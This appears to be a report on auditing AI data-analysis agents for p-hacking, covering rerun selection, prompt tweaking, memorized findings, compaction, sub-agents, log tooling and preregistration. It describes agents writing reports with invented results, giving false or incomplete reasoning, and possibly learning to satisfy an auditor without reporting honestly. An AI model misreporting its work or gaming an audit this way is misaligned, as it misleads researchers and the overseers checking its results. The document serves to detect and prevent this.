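A user can start another run for a dollar or two and delete it without anyone outside knowing. Suppose a user gives an agent ten fresh datasets with no effect, and the agent does one planned test on each. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The user can then share only the transcript of the significant run, which accurately shows a single planned test. If the agent also searches for a significant result within each run, the user needs far fewer runs. At Claude Opus 5.5's false-positive rate of 54% in the simulated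 employment trial, three runs would produce at least one significant finding 90% of the time.

Most users have only one dataset. When they rerun an agent on it, the p-values vary because of the agent's analytic choices and not because of sampling, as Bertran and colleagues point out. An agent that always runs the same test gets the same p-value ten times, so the false-positive rate stays at 5%. If the agent picks at random between two outcomes whose tests are independent, ten runs will almost certainly include both, and the rate rises to 9.75%. It would reach 40% only if the agent ran ten different, independent tests.

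A few choices can account for most of the variation. Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-exchange data, and for each hypothesis a single choice explained up to 95% of the variance in their estimates. For one measure, switching between absolute and signed values moved the median estimate from +1.6% to −0.6% a year. Reruns may therefore add fewer false positives than the formula for independent tests suggests, but a user may need only a few reruns to get either a positive or a negative estimate.

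Replays on subsamples do not reveal whether the user chose the run by its result. If the agent chooses between analyses at random, its selection multiplier is 1, and the p-value appears to need no correction even when the user selected the run this way.

An auditor can get some indication of whether a user discarded other runs by repeating the prompt on the original data. If 3 of 50 repetitions give a significant result, a user who ran the agent once had about a 6% chance of getting one, while a user who ran it ten times had about a 46% chance of getting at least one. That doesn't prove that the user discarded any runs, but readers should know that the reported result is unusual for that prompt.

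### Prompts revised after seeing results

A user can also select results by rewriting the prompt. Kosch and Feger call this "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes.

In the earlier example run, the agent needed twenty tests to find an effect on psychological distress among parents. A user who has read that transcript could start a new run and ask only for the effect on distress at 6 months among parents, adjusted for baseline covariates. The agent would run one test, obtain p = 0.03 and report it accurately. An auditor would find no undisclosed tests and no changes made after seeing a result, and replays would not reveal that the user had chosen the test from earlier results.

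*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) shows how easily users can get the result they want. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded. For every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent reported a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), and the second reported one 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

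The results conflict less than the p-values suggest. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent reached its goal partly by using a less precise analysis. The experiment had only one run per goal, so it can't show how often agents would succeed.

Fa and Culjak argue that the missing evidence is the analyses that nobody ran or published. They want each claim to come with the agent's best attempts to refute it, and they want reviewers to use their own agents to try to refute it as well. Tests chosen by a reviewer would be more informative than tests chosen by the author, who could run twenty and report only those the claim survived.

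### Results the model already knows

The agent may have learned published results for a public dataset during training. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings about soccer referees instead of analysing the data. An auditor can catch this substitution because no executed code produces the reported numbers.

An agent that remembers which analysis worked and runs it first is much harder to catch. Suppose researchers tested thirty outcomes in a public survey and published the one that was significant. An agent trained on the paper may go straight to that outcome, and its transcript will show one test, chosen before the agent read any data. But the researchers chose the outcome using the same data, so the agent's p-value is no more valid than theirs.

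The experimental checks can miss this too, because the agent can look honest on both. In replays on subsamples, it may choose the famous outcome every time, which gives a multiplier of 1. In a planted-null version of the survey, it may test that outcome, find nothing and correctly report that.

Auditors can disguise the variable names, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with the minimum-wage data, or reverse the hypothesis, as Bertran and colleagues did for an experiment on AI-assisted programming. If the agent's choices or conclusions then change, the agent was probably relying on memory. Searching the log for the original authors' names is a weaker check, because an agent can use memorized information without naming its source.

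Prior knowledge is often useful. For example, an agent should know that employment is an obvious outcome for a job-training program. Prior knowledge puts the p-value in doubt only when it comes from the data the agent is about to test, so data collected after the model's training are safer.

### Compaction and sub-agents

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness may replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary includes a promising result but omits seventeen disappointing ones, the agent may write its report without seeing any record of the failures. An auditor who receives only the compacted conversation won't see those results either.

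The agent may also divide the work among sub-agents, which are separate sessions that carry out a task and report back. If eighteen sub-agents each test one outcome and only those with interesting results send back a p-value, the main transcript may contain one test. If none of the effects are real and the tests are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the eighteen is significant at the 0.05 level.

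*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that makes these events easier to find. The software puts a run on a timeline of the model's outputs. Ordinary programs extract compactions, messages from people, token use and sub-agent activity from the log. If the log has no record of a compaction, Transect can infer one from a sudden drop in the amount of text the model is processing, and it keeps inferred events separate from recorded ones. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each stage, with links to the original text.

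Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent launched sub-agents 79 times, received 57 messages from a human operator and went through 8 compactions. The run generated about 13 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), 89% of them in work by sub-agents, so an auditor who read only the main agent's session would have missed most of what happened.

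The labels need checking. By default, Transect classifies a sub-agent by what the main agent asked it to do, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling model may have missed some because it gave each output just one main label. The labelling model classified every output five times and gave 82% of them the same research label each time, but it could have repeated the same mistake.

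Other gaps come from the log itself. Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases in which one session opened a file that another had written, and could not determine the purpose of 558 of them. They warn that a missing record does not mean an event never happened. An auditor can also introduce selection by accident, because Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt by default when a log contains several attempts at a task.

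Nobody appears to have tested Transect as a detector of p-hacking. It accepts custom scanners, so an auditor could add one that lists the statistical tests in every session, including sub-agent sessions.

### Evidence that depends on the agent's candour

Some of the evidence in a transcript is the agent's own account of its work. The rest comes from the harness, which copies the code and its output whether or not the agent is truthful:

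| Evidence | Does it depend on the agent's candour? | How it can mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning and stated reasons | Yes | The agent may not mention what influenced its choice |
| The number of tests given in the write-up | Yes | The agent may miscount or leave some out |
| Summaries written during compaction | Yes, if a model writes them | They may omit failed analyses |
| Sub-agents' reports to the main agent | Yes | They may contain only the best result |
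| Executed code | No | It may call another script that the log does not include |
| Outputs logged by the harness | No | They contain only what the code printed |
| Times and messages from users | No | The harness may not have recorded them all |

If an agent's report or explanation disagrees with its code and outputs, the auditor should rely on the code and outputs. Some of the pilot agents that Bertran and colleagues tested wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. Reading the report or the agent's explanation might not expose this, but comparing the reported numbers with the logged output would.

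Code and outputs do not show why the agent chose one analysis over another. The visible reasoning may give an explanation, but that explanation can be incomplete or false, as the replays of GPT-6-Luna's immigration analysis showed. Some logs contain only a summary of the reasoning or omit it altogether.

An auditor can use stated reasons as leads. If an agent says it removed outliers because of a recording error, the auditor can look for the error in the data. If it says it would have made the same choice anyway, only reruns on other data can test that, and even then the auditor has to trust the agents' descriptions of their analyses.

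### Protecting the log and registering runs

The harness can write its log to storage that the agent cannot change. It can also send an outside organisation a digital fingerprint of each entry, which makes it hard for a user to edit the log later without being detected. However, the log doesn't capture code that someone runs on another computer, and a user can still withhold the entire log.

Exposing discarded runs would require an outside registry that records every run before it starts, along with the prompt, the exact model and a fingerprint of the data. An auditor who received one transcript could then see that the user had started ten runs. If the ten runs were independent and the reported p-value was 0.02, the Šidák correction would raise it to 0.18. This correction is usually too severe for reruns on one dataset, but the auditor would at least know to ask for the other nine results.

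Registration fails if users can explore freely and register only the final run. The organisation that holds the data could prevent this by granting access only through registered runs. That might work for confidential tax or medical records, but not for a public file that anyone can download and analyse with another provider's model. As with human trials, registration also helps only if someone compares the registry with the reports. Kosch and Feger want existing research archives to store preregistered prompts, any later changes to them and the exact model versions. This would provide part of the system that registration needs.

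### Fixing the plan or holding back data

The harness can give the agent the codebook but withhold the data until the agent has saved a specific plan, so that results seen during the run can't influence the plan. But the user may have learned from an earlier run what to ask for, and the model may remember published results. Gunsilius and colleagues also object that specifying everything in advance gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

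Held-out data allow more exploration. The agent searches one half of the dataset freely and saves the code for its chosen analysis. Someone else then runs that code once on the other half. If the two halves are independent and the test is otherwise valid, the false-positive rate is 5% no matter how many analyses the agent tried.

The main drawback of splitting the data is lower statistical power. A test with 80% power on 2,000 participants has about 51% power on 1,000. Splitting is even less practical for small datasets, such as the survey of 46 countries.

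The held-out half is also valid for only one test. If ten runs produce ten different findings, and the user tests them all on that half and keeps the best, the chance of a false positive is back to 40% when the tests are independent. If the dataset is public, the model may also have been trained on results from the full data, in which case the second half was never unseen.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

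*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, June 2026) proposes another way to prevent a user from learning the result in advance. It concerns studies in which a language model makes the measurements, for example by labelling texts. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then preregister the prompt, the settings, the analysis and the rules for which future models are eligible. They run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. They could not have tuned the prompt to that model, because they had no access to it when they wrote the prompt.

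Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks without a true effect. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

The test covered 20 models from four providers and 11 configurations. The configurations differed in wording, examples, sampling settings and whether the model judged items one at a time or in batches. A configuration counted as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

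Of the hacks that had succeeded, 17 of 23 in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%) failed with the next model. Thomas and colleagues had also preregistered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. Seven configurations had produced a false effect with GPT 5.4, the last model released before that date. Six of them failed to produce it with Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

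The diary results are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the successful hacks were probably chance results that any fresh measurement would have exposed. A model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and a one-sided test would require 59 for significance. Only two of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached 59%. About 24% of all combinations reached 53%, and 27% of those did so again with the next model, so success with one model barely predicted success with another. In the review task, about 12% of all combinations were successful, but 26% of those succeeded again, which suggests that some prompts really did mislead more than one model.

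The commitment is essential because a researcher who waited for a new model and then searched again could still find a false effect. Four of the six models released after the preregistration had at least one configuration that produced one. Someone could also preregister several hacks privately. If each of five hacks had an independent 26% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 78% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that registries can reduce this problem by blocking near-duplicates or making every registration public after a delay, and they suggest a public registry for all such analyses.

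Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next model. Thomas and colleagues also found that measuring with the next model detected real effects about as often as measuring again with the same model.

The method relies on a new model producing new data, such as new labels for a set of texts, so it offers little protection when an agent analyses numbers that already exist. If the preregistered plan is to use a particular regression to test psychological distress among parents, the next model will run the same regression on the same sample of participants and get the same p-value of 0.03.

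### Using audit scores as a training reward

A developer might try to reduce p-hacking by training agents to score well with an automated auditor. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on this with analysis agents, so its effects are unknown.

The closest evidence comes from filtering runs by their audit results, which is much weaker selection than training. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, filtering narrowed the gap between the conclusions reached under sceptical and confirmation-seeking prompts but did not remove it.

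Training could strengthen whatever behaviour passes the audit. An agent penalised for undisclosed tests might learn to disclose them, as the developer intends. It might instead learn to compare group averages without running a formal test, print only the best result of a loop, or give a plausible reason before every change. Rewarding the agent for reasoning that looks honest could make that reasoning less useful as evidence, because the agent could improve its score by changing what it writes without changing how it selects results.

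If an auditor tends to wrongly flag abandoned experiments as selective reporting, an agent trained on its verdicts might learn to run fewer robustness checks.

A developer could instead reward correct answers on datasets with and without planted effects. Using only datasets without effects would teach the agent that it is always safest to report no effect. Even with both, the agent might learn to recognise artificial data and behave differently with real data. The developer should therefore keep some datasets and audit methods out of training and use them to check whether the agent reports less selectively or has only become harder to catch.
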